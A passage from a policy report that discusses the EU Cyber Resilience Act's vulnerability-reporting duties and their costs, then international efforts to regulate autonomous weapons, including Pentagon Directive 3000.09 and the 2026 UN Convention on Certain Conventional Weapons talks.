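The other objection is that engineers who write reports have less time to fix the flaw. A small company with one security engineer could plausibly have this problem during the first three days of an attack. Companies made a similar complaint about CIRCIA. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes concerns that the proposed definition of an incident would flood CISA with minor reports, and that the rule would overlap with others.

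The deadlines in the Cyber Resilience Act leave some room for this. The early warning needs little detail, the 72-hour report may contain only what the company knows so far, and the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due only after a remedy exists. Reporting a flaw does not by itself increase the company's liability. The heavier paperwork, such as the risk assessment and the list of components, comes before the sale and could even speed up a repair.

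The law firm Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) predicts that the reporting duties will put more pressure on companies to fix vulnerabilities. This is an opinion, and the duties are only about three months old, too new to compare repairs before and after. But some repairs were slow without them. SharkNinja, for example, took about four months to fix the flaw in its vacuums.

Costs could still delay some updates to older products. A product sold before December 11, 2027, has to meet the full requirements only if its maker substantially modifies it after that date. A maker might therefore avoid giving an old robot a new function or a very different model, because the change could make the whole product subject to the act. A narrow security repair is less likely to do so. The incentive is a problem mainly when the only good way to repair a model is to replace it with a very different one.

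Early reports can describe flaws that nobody has fixed, so a leak from the reporting system could help attackers. The benefit of fast reporting therefore depends partly on how well the authorities protect that system. The act allows national teams to delay sharing a report in exceptional cases, and the European Commission adopted detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025.

### Weapons outside the product laws

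Neither European act covers purely military systems, but international humanitarian law applies to them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties concern how attacks are carried out, and do not set a maximum error rate for a model or require its maker to publish test results.

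US policy is more specific about design. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every target. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive also calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, which should include decoys. It is an internal policy, so the government can change it without a new law or treaty.

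Countries have discussed international rules for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding.

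Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

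The review conference in Geneva ended on November 21 with a compromise under which government experts will develop an instrument over the next two years and recommend its legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement" that keeps a binding treaty possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the compromise a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and limits on the rest.

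The Red Cross also pointed to an October vote in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations. That is more states than belong to the convention, and the General Assembly does not need consensus. Supporters could try to negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other countries did for landmines in 1997, but it would not bind the military powers that refused to join.
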